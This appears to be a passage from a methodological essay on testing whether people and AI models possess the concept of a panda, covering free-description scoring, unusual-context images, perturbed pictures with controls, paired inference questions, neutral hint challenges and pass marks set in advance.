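| Internal evidence (model only) | Researchers alter the state that seems to track pandas | Answers about pandas hardly change, or all answers change alike | The state supports right answers elsewhere, but something identifiable blocks it here |

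In a fair test, people and models describe the pictures in their own words, so a restricted list of labels cannot cause the errors. Free answers take more care to score. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) distinguishes recognition errors, as when a model took a lamp for a second gun, from omissions, where a model recognised something relevant, such as a hospital ward, but left it out of its description. Testers should ask a follow-up question before counting an omission as a failure to recognise. Judges should score the descriptions without knowing whether a person or a model produced them.

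Pictures of a panda in an office and of an empty panda enclosure separate the panda from its usual surroundings. *ORIC* (2025) does this on a large scale, with questions about objects in unlikely places and about absent objects that would have suited the scene. People checked 300 of its questions and found six faulty ones, where either the label was wrong or the setting was not really surprising. A panda test needs a similar check because people may not agree on what counts as unusual.

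The person sees the same perturbed pictures as the model, and also a set perturbed with robust classifiers, which come closest to targeting human vision. The researchers fix the strength of the perturbations before seeing any results. Perturbations turned upside down serve as a control, as they did for Elsayed and colleagues. To identify the cause of the model's errors, the researchers then remove the suspected interference from its internal activity and retest it on ordinary pictures.

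The inference questions come in pairs, such as "A panda has been locked in the shed since Monday. What does it need?" and the same question about a toy panda. A correct answer to only one is weak evidence that a model has the concept, because the model may have learned to associate "panda" with bamboo in any context. Other questions combine familiar ideas in new ways, such as what would go wrong if a panda took over the keeper's job.

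To test whether a subject can use a hint, the tester gives the same neutral challenge after every description, right or wrong: "Look again. Could it be a different animal?" Suppose a model describes 60 pictures correctly and 40 wrongly, and the challenge leads it to correct 30 of the errors but also to abandon 45 of the correct answers. It changed its answer in 75 per cent of cases either way, so the second look did not help it tell its wrong answers from its right ones. A person who corrected 30 errors but abandoned only three correct answers would have used the picture. A more specific hint, such as "Look at the fur around the eyes", also needs a control. If it leads the model to call a gibbon a panda, the hint itself suggested the answer.

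Before testing the model, the researchers should set the pass marks and decide what each combination of results would mean. One reasonable pass mark for each behavioural part is the score that 95 per cent of the human participants reach. If a subject fails the inferences and the hints under fair conditions, it lacks the concept on every account that requires more than sorting or tracking. A subject that fails with pictures but passes the inferences is like the patient with agnosia, who has the concept but cannot recognise pandas by sight. If it fails only on perturbed pictures, the verdict on its visual competence depends on the cause of the failure, but on accounts based on inference it still has the concept. Low error consistency with people would show that the subject sees differently, but would not be evidence that it lacks the concept.

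A subject may be unable to take some tests in the battery. Skipping the pictures does not count against the blind zoologist. A bare classifier cannot answer questions in words, which would be only a performance constraint if it had knowledge it could not express. Researchers can look for that knowledge in its internal activity, for instance by checking whether anything there connects pandas with animals in general and affects its answers. If a thorough search finds nothing, the inability to use words does not explain the classifier's failure.

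Someone may still attribute a failure to an obstacle that nobody listed beforehand. The fair response is to remove the obstacle and repeat the test with new pictures and questions. Until then, the failure counts as the researchers said it would.
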